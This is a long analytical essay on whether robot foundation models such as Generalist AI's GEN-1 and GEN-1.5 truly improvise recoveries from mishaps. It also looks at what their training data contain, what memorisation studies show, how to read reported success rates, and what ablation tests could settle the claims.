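One such robot is Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. In August 2025, the company announced new work on Atlas with the Toyota Research Institute. In the main demonstration, Atlas takes parts of Spot, the company's four-legged robot, from a cart and puts them on shelves and into bins. If a part falls on the floor or a bin lid closes, Atlas deals with it and continues. Some press coverage described this ability as having appeared without training.

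The developers' own account contradicts that. Boston Dynamics writes that the first versions of the policy could not react to such mishaps. The team then demonstrated recoveries by remote control, added the recordings to the training data and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. The company says the robot reacts "purely through the experiences observed in training". In the press release, which RoboticsTomorrow published as *AI-Powered Robot by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute Takes a Key* (2025), Russ Tedrake of the Toyota Research Institute similarly says that developers add skills "quickly via demonstrations from humans" and that stronger models need fewer demonstrations.

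Atlas shows that deliberate demonstrations are enough to produce convincing recoveries, even from mishaps that would stop most robots. A viewer who saw only the video could easily have mistaken these recoveries for improvisation. Boston Dynamics says that policies trained on many tasks seem to recover better than specialist policies, which is close to Generalist's view of pretraining, but it describes emergent behaviour as something the team is moving towards.

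Atlas also weakens the case against remote operation. The operator wears a virtual reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and gets touch information through vibrations in the controllers, so the loop between sensing and acting is less disrupted than Generalist's description suggests. Developers could usually run the resulting policies at one and a half to two times the speed of the demonstrations without much loss of performance. However, Atlas generally carries out 0.8 seconds of movement before planning again, which is fast enough to pick up a part from the floor but probably too slow to catch one as it falls.

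### Corrections and practice at Physical Intelligence

Physical Intelligence's robots learn from their own mistakes. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start with a model that has learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, fine-tune it on one task and let it practise. People record whether each attempt succeeded. On some attempts, an operator watches and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a serious mistake. The recording then shows how to recover from a situation the robot got into itself.

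A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until the task is finished. If a movement brings the robot sufficiently closer to finishing than expected, the method labels it as good, and otherwise as bad. It always labels the operator's corrections as good. The policy then trains on all the movements, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is put to use, the policy runs with the label set to good.

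The value function is needed because the cause of a failure often occurs well before the failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot struggling to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. A policy trained only on the last few seconds would learn to change the insertion, but it is better to learn to change the grasp, which makes some recoveries unnecessary.

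Practice and corrections together more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a narrower test, the starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time. These figures do not show how many successes involved a recovery, because a robot can finish the task more often either by avoiding mistakes or by learning to repair them.

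Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who intervenes disturbs the task, that the quality of corrections varies, and that operators can't correct subtle things like overall speed this way. DAgger's theory assumes an expert who can give the right action for any situation, which a person with a remote control can't do. Practice is also limited, because the robot explores mostly through small random variations in what it already does. A very different strategy, such as bracing a part against an edge, would probably have to come from a person or be found by chance.

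Box assembly also took a lot of practice, with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an operator stepping in for each of the two rounds. At even two minutes per attempt, that is 32 hours of robot time per round, compared with the one hour of robot data that Generalist reports per task for GEN-1. If that hour includes practice, GEN-1 had little chance to learn from its own mistakes, and recordings of people must account for much of its ability to recover. If the hour excludes practice, GEN-1 may have learned some of its recoveries by trial and error.

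## What it means that a motion was not explicitly taught

Saying that nobody taught a robot a motion may mean that no one programmed the motion, that the fine-tuning data for the task do not contain it, that the pretraining data do not contain it, or that no reward during practice favoured it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

### Four claims about the bag and the washer

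The claim that the motion was not programmed is the easiest to establish, because it is true of every movement a learned policy makes, including routine ones. The only exception would be if the software around the model included a hand-written routine for stuck bags. But Generalist AI credits the recoveries to pretraining and calls them emergent, which would be false if an engineer had scripted them.

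Most people probably take "not taught" to mean absent from the task's own data. That claim is fairly easy to check, because watching an hour of robot data takes about an hour. Zeng checked this for the baggie, but nobody has reported doing so for the snagged plush toy. The remark in Forbes that the robot wasn't supposed to pick up the bag describes the job, not the recordings. If a demonstrator once lifted a bag to free a toy, the data would contain an example even though lifting bags was never part of the job. For the washer, the only evidence is statements from the company and Barry. Both claims are plausible. But the hour includes only robot data, so if staff also recorded the job with data hands, someone would have to watch those recordings too.

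GEN-1's half a million hours of pretraining recordings would take 57 years to play without a break, so nobody can check them by watching. Generalist has not reported searching the data for shaken bags or regrasped washers.

Reinforcement learning can teach a motion that no person demonstrated or singled out for reward. Generalist lists it among GEN-1's methods, and a reward for a properly filled bag strengthens whatever movements led to one. If a robot jerks a bag by chance during practice and the toy drops in, training makes the policy more likely to jerk the next bag that looks similar. Generalist could rule this out by showing that the policy shakes a bag to free a snagged toy before any practice. It has not reported such a test or said which tasks included practice.

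For both the bag and the washer, the reports establish only that no one programmed the motion. They make it fairly likely that the task's data did not contain it, but they do not settle the claims about pretraining and reward.

### Which training distribution?

Generalist wrote that GEN-0's robots did "just a little more" than one would expect from their task-specific data. In its later post about GEN-1, it called the recoveries "well outside the training distribution" but did not specify which training data it meant.

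If the later post also refers to the task's data, the only difference between the two statements is that GEN-1 departs further from its demonstrations than GEN-0 did. If it refers to all the training data, the claim is much stronger and hard to reconcile with the company's view that its models learn recoveries from recordings of people. If people in those recordings regrasp slipping parts all the time, regrasping a washer can't be very different from what they show.

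The claim is also true on a very strict reading, but uninformative. GEN-1's pretraining data contain no robots, so everything a robot does with the model is outside the pretraining distribution, even picking up a washer in the normal way. The most sensible reading is the narrow one, that the recoveries are missing from the task's data.

### What half a million hours probably contain

On that reading, a sceptic can object that the robot is only repeating what it saw people do. Forbes remarked that shaking the bag is "muscle memory" for a human worker. If so, recordings of human workers should include plenty of it. Even if people shook a bag to settle its contents only once every 1,000 hours, half a million hours would contain 500 examples. Regrasping a small metal part is probably far more common than that.

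Shaking a bag when a plush toy snags is generalisation, even if the training data includes a person shaking a similar bag. The robot's arms differ from a person's in reach, strength and speed of response, so the same shake needs different commands. The policy also has to produce the shake at the right moment, in a task whose demonstrations presumably went smoothly, and then return to the task.

Experiments at Physical Intelligence suggest that such a transfer can change the motion itself. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model the company released in April 2026. The model had learned to fold shirts from data recorded mostly on small, light robots. The researchers ran it on a pair of much heavier industrial arms, and its training data for those arms included other tasks but no laundry. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table.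 On the large arms, the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the arms' position better. It succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as ten experienced operators trying the task on those arms for the first time (80.6%).

Ai and colleagues admit that they often can't tell which tasks their model has been trained on. A related skill may be in the data under another label, or as an incidental part of another job, and the model may mostly be recombining what was there. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because users benefit either way from not having to collect new data. That seems right for someone who just wants bags filled, but less convincing for someone who has to predict which mishaps a robot can handle. If recoveries are adapted from human ones, robots should do well with slips and snags that people often deal with, and badly with faults that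 only robots have, such as a gripper that closes late.

### GEN-1.5 and the dustpan

Generalist AI came closer to testing these claims in August 2026 with GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. A person does the task with a pair of handheld grippers, and staff put the recording into the model's 30-second input window. The robot then starts work without any change to the model's parameters. Generalist AI reports an average success rate of 59% across 10 short tasks, including handling zippers, opening jars and taking money out of wallets. Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%.

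These figures measure how quickly the model learns a task, not how well it improvises. Ten training steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, and Generalist compares learning from so little data to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". A small change in parameters can still have a large effect on behaviour, so the percentage alone proves little. But five minutes of brushing or unzipping cannot teach a model how to grip and push things in general, so most of that ability must come from pretraining. This makes it more believable that the model goes beyond the task's data, but less believable that it goes far beyond the pretraining data.

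In *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, Li Yuan (2026) reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, is optimistic about GEN-1.5 but similarly cautious. Fan warns that learning from one demonstration depends on how far the new task is from the pretraining data. If the model has already seen very similar zippers and wallets, the result is less impressive.

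Generalist says it did not build the test tasks into the pretraining data, and did not train the model to learn from single demonstrations or to improvise. Learning from single demonstrations without such training would be unusual. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) compares GEN-1.5 with similar models from other developers and concludes that the ability to learn from a demonstration in the input does not seem to arise naturally in robots. Developers often have to train for it specifically.

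The best evidence of untaught motion comes from a sweeping task. Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of recordings in which people brushed a block into a bowl, then gave the robot other objects in place of the brush. When given a banana, the robot used it to sweep the block into the bowl. The demonstrations had already shown sweeping, so only the use of a banana was new.

The dustpan led to a bigger departure. Li Yuan describes the robot using its other hand to push the block onto the dustpan, then lifting the dustpan and tipping the block into the bowl. Generalist says the robot did this in several ways but does not report how many attempts failed with either the banana or the dustpan.

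This case is better documented than the bag or the washer. The demonstrations last only five minutes, so anyone at the company could watch them all, and Generalist states that none shows a dustpan used this way. It describes the fine-tuning as training on demonstrations and doesn't mention practice, so reward is an unlikely source of the motion, which leaves the pretraining data.

### The search through 1,891,392 scenes

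Generalist says that, to the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data do not contain a dustpan used in this way. It says the same, with the same caveat, about another test, in which the robot removed a piece of paper covering the bowl before putting the block in. For the sweeping task, it also searched 1,891,392 scenes for the most similar activities and published the results. It says the nearest examples "bear little resemblance to the task".

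This is more than most developers do, and far more than Generalist reported for GEN-1. But the company describes the method as a nearest-neighbour language search, which means it compared descriptions in words. Software for this kind of search typically converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and returns the descriptions closest to the query. Generalist calls the results approximate and doesn't give the query or the descriptions.

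Descriptions usually name objects and purposes, so a search by words can miss the most similar motions even when it works perfectly. People slide something flat under an object, lift it and tip it when they serve a slice of cake, scoop up spilled rice with a piece of card, or move chopped onions from a board to a pan. For a robot with a dustpan, these are probably more useful examples than someone sweeping a floor, but a search for "dustpan" would rank the floor-sweeping first.

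The search could also miss brief motions inside longer recordings. If the scenes covered the half a million hours reported for GEN-1, they would average about 16 minutes each. A 16-minute recording can contain hundreds of small movements, and a short description will mention very few of them. If the scenes are much shorter, they probably cover only part of the data, and the rest went unsearched. Generalist does not say which is true.

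The claim also depends on what counts as "this way". Lifting dirt and tipping it into a container is the normal use of a dustpan, and recordings from homes, warehouses and factories very likely include someone emptying one into a bin. Generalist may well be right that nobody used a dustpan to put a block into a bowl, but a model trained on recordings of people emptying dustpans would need to generalize much less to do that.

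Physical Intelligence had similar trouble finding out how its π0.7 model had learned about air fryers. The company's web announcement, *π0.7* (2026), says that staff found two relevant recordings of their own "after a lot of searching", along with some data from a public collection. In both recordings a robot was putting the basket back into an air fryer or moving it, and the labels named the air fryer. A motion that has no name, such as steadying a part against an edge, would be even harder to find.

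### Do robot policies memorise?

The objection about half a million hours assumes that policies can repeat motions from their training data, and recent research shows that some do little more than that. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a common type of policy that starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a movement, much as image generators produce pictures. They trained one to grasp a cup, using one demonstration for each of 30 positions on a table and none inside a square in the middle. Then they placed the cup between the training positions, moved it slowly through the square, and added distracting objects. They also gave the policy pictures of a cat and a dog.

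To measure copying, they compared each movement the policy produced with the two most similar movements in the training data:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\text{robot},\ \text{nearest})}{d(\text{nearest},\ \text{second nearest})}$$

Here d is the average distance between two movements. A score of 1 means the robot replayed a training movement exactly, and 0.5 means it moved halfway between two of them. For example, if the two nearest training movements average 5 cm apart and the robot's movement averages 0.25 cm from one of them, the score is 1 − 0.25/5, or 0.95.

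The policy almost always replayed one of its training movements, even when given an image of a cat. When the cup was between two positions, it replayed the movement for a nearby position instead of blending movements. He and colleagues then built a plain lookup table that finds the most similar training image and plays back its stored movement. On small datasets, the table worked as well as the original policy and computed its movements about 300 times faster.

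A policy like this can still appear to improvise. It looks up a new movement whenever it processes new images, so after a slip it may replay one from a completely different point in the task. It could set down a bumped washer and pick it up again this way, but it could turn the washer in mid-air with the other hand only if a similar movement was stored.

Larger models showed related weaknesses. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) examined three vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks whose test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. Models that scored over 90% on the standard test often dropped to zero when objects were in new positions. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, it still reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. The newest of the three models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5,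 did somewhat better, succeeding 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, while the others failed every time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) found that success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, such as a different camera angle or starting pose for the robot.

Results on that second benchmark have since improved. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an overall score of 84.6% for π0.5. But overall scores can hide the weakness that matters most for recovery. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that LaST₀, a recent model, succeeded 86.5% of the time under different lighting but only 36.3% of the time when the robot started in a different pose. Of the benchmark's changes, an unfamiliar pose is probably the closest to what a robot faces after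 a knock.

These findings can't be applied directly to GEN-1. He and colleagues used 30 demonstrations, and they expect the amount of data to matter. In a toy example, they trained a large network on points from the outline of a star. With 20 points it reproduced only those points, but with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. They wrote in 2025 that robot policies had not yet moved from reproducing their data to generalizing from it. GEN-1's half a million hours of recordings may have changed that, but it is also trained on a much smaller dataset for each task, which could make it more likely to replay what it was shown. Generalist observed that GEN-1.5 improvises more after fewer fine-tuning steps, which is consistent with both ideas.

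### A test that would settle the matter

Generalist could test whether the dustpan motion depends on similar examples by removing them from the training data and retraining the model. It would have to find those examples by comparing motions rather than words, which should be feasible because the recordings include the grippers' paths as well as video. Software could look for any stretch in which a gripper slides something flat under an object, lifts it and tips it. The search should also include mirror images of the motion, since Generalist's robots often swap hands.

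Researchers already have tools for this kind of search, though they built them to select training data. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) describes two. FlowRetrieval finds demonstrations with similar optical flow (the pattern of movement from one video frame to the next), and STRAP retrieves short pieces of longer recordings.

After removing the matches, Generalist would train one model on the remaining data and a second on data with the same number of hours removed at random. Without the second model, a worse result might only reflect the loss of data. Ai and colleagues made a similar comparison with π0.7. They trained one version without the 20% of the data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first version did much worse on new tasks, which shows that variety matters but not which recordings a particular motion came from.

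Both models would then get the same five minutes of brushing demonstrations and be tested many times with the same dustpan, in random order. The scorers should not know which model is running. The Toyota Research Institute ran blind, randomised trials of this kind for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) and found that pretraining on many tasks made policies more successful and more robust.

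If the model without similar examples stopped lifting the block while the other continued, the motion must have depended on those examples. If both still lifted it about equally often, the model without them would have put the motion together from less similar ones. The most likely result is perhaps a partial drop in how often that model lifts the block, and repeating the test with stricter and looser definitions of "similar" would show how far the model can generalize from its examples. The same procedure would work for the shaken bag and the two-handed washer, but since GEN-1 may have practised those jobs, Generalist would have to test each policy both before and after practice.

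The main obstacle is cost, because the test needs at least two models like GEN-1.5, which had been in pretraining for over eight months when Generalist announced it. Smaller models would be cheaper, but they might not show the behaviour, because GEN-0's smallest versions soon stopped benefiting from more data. Searching the training data for a motion, without any retraining, would cost much less. The search could not prove that the model invented the motion, but it might quickly show that the data already contained it.

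## What it means that the robot connects ideas

In April 2026, some coverage said that GEN-1 connects ideas from different places to solve new problems. The claim is that a robot running GEN-1 can handle a problem that is new to it by using things it learned separately. That wording does not appear in Generalist's launch post, its follow-up post or its post on GEN-1.5. It may come from something a researcher said in a company video, which is also the source of Felix Yanwei Wang's machine-translated remarks.

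Generalist AI's closest written statement to the claim that the robot connects ideas is about GEN-1.5. The company says that, to follow a single demonstration, the model must "infer the goal from the demonstration, repurpose existing knowledge, and improvise" when the objects start in different places. In April, SiliconANGLE reported a stronger claim from the researchers, that GEN-1 "plans and works around its training". The launch post does not describe the model as planning.

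### Reuse, joining and working out a means

"Connecting ideas" could simply mean reusing a skill in a new setting. For example, after ten training steps on five minutes of jar-opening data, GEN-1.5 could also twist the lids off cups and bottles it had never seen, which need a different grip and wrist rotation.

Joining asks for more. The robot does two things in a row that no recording shows together, and supplies the movements that link them.

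The strongest reading is that the robot works out a means to a goal. It takes a step because that will help later, even if the step achieves nothing by itself or seems to undo progress. For example, it might pull a snagged toy out of a bag to put it in the other way round.

All of these readings fit the robot Forbes described. It may have reused a shake from another job, or joined lifting, shaking and putting back for the first time, or worked out that the toy had to get to the bottom somehow. The movements would look the same on video in each case. Telling them apart would require blocking the usual remedy and seeing what the robot does instead.

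Suppose staff clip the bag to the conveyor belt so the robot cannot lift it. A robot that can only reuse its shake will grip the bag and tug, probably over and over. A robot that can join skills might pull off the clip, using a motion from another job, and then shake the bag. A robot that had worked out what was wrong would do the same, so staff also need a trial with a clip that is attached to the bag but doesn't hold it down. If the robot removes the harmless clip too, it is probably just reacting to clips. If it leaves the clip on and shakes the bag, it more likely removes clips only when they are in the way.

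The test would need more than one obstacle, because the training data might include people dealing with clips. Staff could use a weight on the bag in some trials and tape in others, or hold the robot's second arm still so that it has to press the toy down with the first. They should also record how the robot reaches the goal, because one that thrashes about until the toy drops has succeeded by luck.

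### William James, a thermostat and a washer

This test is close to one that William James described in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo trying to reach Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings stay pressed against it, but Romeo will climb a wall that separates him from Juliet or find another way round. He can change his path to reach the same end, which the filings cannot do. Generalist AI cites a shortened version of this idea in its launch post, that intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal by different means.

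The shortened version is easy to satisfy. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in mild weather and in a frost, so it reaches the same goal under different conditions. But its only means is switching on the heater. It runs the heater longer if someone opens a window, and if someone unplugs the heater, it keeps signaling for heat, much like the filings against the card. A thermostat that also controls an air conditioner has two means, but an engineer decided in advance which temperature would trigger each.

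GEN-1 does better than the simple thermostat because it can regrasp a bumped washer in three ways that differ in kind. It may or may not do better than the thermostat with the air conditioner. If each position of the washer always brings the same response, training has produced a longer list of triggers than an engineer would have written, and Romeo is the wrong comparison.

Generalist could check by knocking the washer into the same position every time and removing one option, for instance by covering the surface where the robot would set it down. If the robot then braced the washer in the slot or used its other hand, it would come much closer to meeting James's criterion. Because the cover also changes the camera image, staff would need to compare it with a similar-looking cover that still lets the robot set the washer down, for the same reason as the harmless clip.

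### One model and no separate planner

Some robots have a component that chooses the next step. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, a newsletter that compared Generalist with its rivals after the GEN-1 release, describes two such designs from Physical Intelligence. In π0.5, the model first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts the motor commands for it. In Hi Robot, one model interprets a person's request and outputs the next step in plain language, and another model turns that step into movement. In both designs, engineers can read the chosen step and compare it with what the robot does.

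GEN-1 does everything in one model, using Harmonic Reasoning, the method Generalist AI introduced with GEN-0 so that its models could think and act at the same time. The newsletter quotes the company's definition, an interplay between "asynchronous, continuous-time streams of sensing and acting tokens". Tokens are the small units a model divides its data into. Asynchronous means that neither stream has to wait for the other, so new camera images can reach the model during a movement. According to the newsletter, Generalist unfortunately gives no further detail.

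That definition of Harmonic Reasoning does not mention reasoning, despite the name. The launch post uses Harmonic Reasoning to explain how GEN-1 works so fast, but does not mention it in the passage on improvisation. A model that senses while it moves can notice a snag sooner, but it still needs a way to choose a response.

GEN-1 may still plan without a separate planner, because a single network can learn to take later steps into account. In its essay on physical commonsense, Generalist AI describes an earlier demonstration in which a person shows a robot a Lego structure and the robot builds copies. One model chooses the next brick and also nudges and reorients the bricks. Generalist's *beyond world models* (2026) says that GEN-1 is not "just a world model", so part of it could still predict how a scene will change. A model with that ability could compare the likely results of two movements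 before making either. Generalist does not say whether GEN-1 does this.

### Two demonstrations in one prompt

The best evidence that the robot connects ideas comes from GEN-1.5. Generalist AI staff recorded one demonstration of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, with no transition between them. They then placed both recordings in the model's 30-second input window. The robot unzipped the pouch and then took out the money. Between the two tasks, it repositioned its hands, regrasped the pouch and recovered from errors. The company says those motions appear in neither recording.

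The smooth transition is more impressive because the jump from one recording to the other was also new to the model. Its pretraining used unbroken stretches of activity, so it had never received input that skipped from one moment to another.

However, staff chose the two demonstrations and put them in a sensible order, so the robot did not have to discover that a pouch needs to be open before anyone can take money out of it. Staff could test whether the robot can work this out by putting the money demonstration first. If it still started by unzipping the pouch, it would be acting on what the goal requires rather than on the order of the demonstrations.

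The linking motions may also be common in the pretraining data, even though neither prompt contains them. People who unzip a pouch usually take something out next. Staff could make the test harder by pairing tasks that people seldom do together, such as unzipping a pouch and then seating a Lego brick. Generalist reports no success rate for combined prompts. Its average for single prompts was 59%, so a chain of two probably fails fairly often. If each half succeeded independently at that rate, both would succeed about 35% of the time.

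Generalist offers a possible explanation that doesn't involve goals. Physical work is full of repeated cycles, and a model trained on it may learn to detect a pattern and continue it, as language models do with text. A robot that has just "seen" unzipping followed by taking out money would then repeat that sequence. The linking motions would be those that usually fill such a gap in recordings of people.

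The bowl covered with a sheet of paper is the most interesting case for judging whether the robot can work out a means to an end. Generalist had fine-tuned the model for a single training step on five minutes of data in which the bowl was always open, and the robot cleared the paper away before putting the block in. Sometimes it then put the paper back on the bowl, which the task didn't require. People often put a cover back after opening something, so the model may have picked up the whole routine from them, including the removal. Generalist could find out more by leaving a sheet of paper next to an open bowl and seeing whether the robot moves it anyway.

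### Skills from other bodies

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in the same month as GEN-1, provides similar evidence. Its shirt folding on heavy industrial arms was reuse, because the model had already learned to fold on smaller robots. Its use of an air fryer, which its training data barely covered, comes closer to joining. The model could load a sweet potato into the fryer when a person talked it through the job one step at a time. π0.7 produced the movements, but the person supplied the order of the steps, much as Generalist's staff did with the pouch.

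Skills can also pass from people to robots. Physical Intelligence found in earlier work that its models could make good use of videos of people only after pretraining on a wide enough range of scenes, tasks and robots. Generalist trains in the opposite order, starting with data from people and adding robot data at the end, so GEN-1 depends on this transfer for nearly everything it does.

The data hands make this easier because they resemble a robot's grippers. But Generalist AI reports that a robot running GEN-1.5 can sometimes reproduce a task even when a person has just demonstrated it with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras. A bare hand has five fingers and the gripper has two, so the robot can't be copying the finger movements. It must be picking up something less specific, such as where the object should end up or which part of it has to turn. The model can also follow a demonstration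 recorded entirely in simulation, although its pretraining contained no simulated data.

### Robots that can state a plan

A robot driven by a general language model can describe what it is about to do. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the approach to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in 2022. Asked to clean up a spill, its language model would list steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill. It could choose a rag over a placemat by drawing on what people have written about both. But it could not move the arm, so other software had to turn each step into motion.

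GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can output target positions for the gripper. It briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, ahead of specialized models such as π0.5. In November, OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research group because its general models had proved directly useful for robots, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026).

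Astra's early results varied widely by task. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), published in October, found that the model could recover from failures and learn from demonstrations in its input, but that its success depended heavily on the task. It did better when it specified where the gripper should go than when it set the angle of each joint. Researchers at the robotics company Galbot paired Astra with π0.5 and reached 48% on part of RoboDojo. Their study, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), describes a gap between making useful decisions about a task and controlling a robot reliably.

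Being able to describe a movement is different from being able to make it. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) used Astra to control a two-armed robot in several ways, with 20 scenes per test. When Astra chose from a list of ready-made movements, each described in words, it succeeded 25% of the time at putting a single object into a container. When it wrote a conventional control program, the program succeeded 60% of the time on that test and 30% on a harder one with several objects and containers. Most of the program's failures came from cases that the code did not cover, such as oddly shaped clamps. When Astra looked at the scene and directed the movements itself, it succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test. Toropov's test is small, but it suggests that even a language model manipulates objects best when it does not have to choose from a list of named actions.

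Speed remains a serious problem for recoveries. In a Galbot test of walking in simulation, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, for a total of nearly 2.8 hours. The researchers paused the simulated physics during each call, which would be impossible with a real washer. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra doesn't react well enough to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot.

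These limits are shifting quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (23 November 2026) ranks language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every specialized design. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the top policy now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. The leading model's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold over the same period, so the puzzle piece may already be a poor guide to what robots can do. Playground still describes robots as slow and most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

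When a language model controls a robot, researchers can also see what the robot carries over from one situation to another. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which a model controls a simulated humanoid. The model practises each of ten tasks five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. If the model had noted that shaking the bag frees a stuck toy, researchers could delete that note and see whether the model still shook the bag. To remove a comparable piece of experience from GEN-1, they would have to retrain it.

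A model can state a sensible plan without that plan affecting the robot's movements, so the plan alone doesn't prove how the robot chose them. Researchers can test whether the plan affects the movement by changing one step of the plan and checking whether the movement changes with it.

### What "ideas" and "figures out" add

Generalist writes in its launch post that when a shirt ends up in a very unexpected position, the model "figures out how to recover". Anyone watching would see a crumpled shirt, some movements and a folded shirt, all of which "the robot recovers" would cover. "Figures out" also means that the model didn't already have the answer and found it on the spot, and Generalist gives no evidence for this. Li Yuan adds the same kind of claim when writing that GEN-1.5 reasoned out by itself how to use the banana and the dustpan.

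There is a reasonable case for such language. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people may describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals when this helps predict its behaviour, as it does with a chess computer. Someone who thinks of a robot as trying to get the toy into the bag will expect it to respond to a snag, a fold or a half-closed opening, without needing a separate rule for each. The description is short, and it can turn out to be wrong. If the robot tugs at a clipped bag for ten minutes, "shakes bags that look like this" was a better guide to its behaviour than "trying to get the toy in".

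The bare-handed demonstrations give some support to the word "ideas". Whatever the robot learns from a human hand and applies with a gripper is more abstract than a motion, and "idea" is an ordinary word for something like that. But the word fits awkwardly with Generalist AI's own argument that physical commonsense cannot be put into statements and "lives in the loop between sensing and action". On that view, neither a person who catches a slipping jug nor a robot that learned from recordings of such catches is connecting ideas.

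The practical objection is that these words encourage people to expect too much. A person who figures out that shaking a bag frees a toy will probably try the same with a box or a sleeve, and will know not to shake a bag of eggs. Readers who learn that a robot "figured out" the shake may assume that it can make the same judgements. "Reused a shake" or "joined two demonstrations" would be duller, but would describe only the behaviour Generalist has shown.

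## How strong the evidence for recovery is

Generalist has published figures for how often GEN-1 finishes a task, but only examples of how it recovers when something goes wrong. The figures are impressive, but they provide little evidence about recovery, because a robot can finish nearly every task by avoiding problems rather than recovering from them.

### The success rates

Generalist AI gives success rates for three tasks, comparing GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

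| Task | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | GEN-0 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |
| Average | 99% | 64% | 19% |

The averages of 64% and 19% that Generalist quotes therefore come from these three tasks alone. The launch post opens with the claim that GEN-1 reaches 99% "on tasks where previous models achieve 64%", which sounds as if it covers more tasks. The previous models are GEN-0 as of November 2025. Generalist notes that it had already improved GEN-0 by the time it showed a similar packing task at the GTC conference, so GEN-1 may not account for the whole gap.

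Generalist does not report how many attempts each percentage is based on, which affects how precise a figure like 99% is. If 99% means 99 successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 94.5% and almost 100%. If it means 990 in 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 98.2% to 99.5%. The launch post also leaves out what counted as a success and whether the people scoring the attempts knew which model was running.

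Generalist AI described more careful testing for its GEN-0 models. In blind comparisons, it plotted standard errors, which show how much a result might vary by chance. It also had different people, in entirely different places, collect the pretraining data and the task data. It may have taken the same care with GEN-1 without mentioning it. Even if it didn't, the gap between 50% and 99% on vacuums is too large to be luck unless the number of attempts was tiny.

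### Long runs without intervention

Generalist also shows GEN-1 repeating tasks for long stretches with nobody stepping in. A simple rule turns such a run into a limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails a share p of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p = 3/n$$

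A robot with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n attempts without a failure less than 5% of the time. After such a run, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three. The table applies this rule to GEN-1's runs and also gives the chance that a robot with a success rate of exactly 99% would complete each run without a failure.

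| Task | Length of run | Failure rate below, if nothing failed | Chance of such a run at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 42% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% | 37% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Servicing vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1 in 70 million |

The block run is the strongest evidence. Generalist gives no success rate for blocks, but if all 1,800 attempts succeeded, the robot fails less than once in 600 attempts.

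The box, phone and vacuum runs are harder to reconcile with the reported rates. At a success rate of exactly 99%, the chance of completing all three runs without a failure is below 1%. The true rates may be higher, since Generalist sometimes writes "99%+", or staff may have kept going until they got a run worth showing. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time needs to attempt about 650 boxes on average to fold 200 in a row correctly, which takes only a little over two hours at 12.1 seconds a box. Picking the best run is reasonable for a video, but the rule of three doesn't apply to a run chosen that way.

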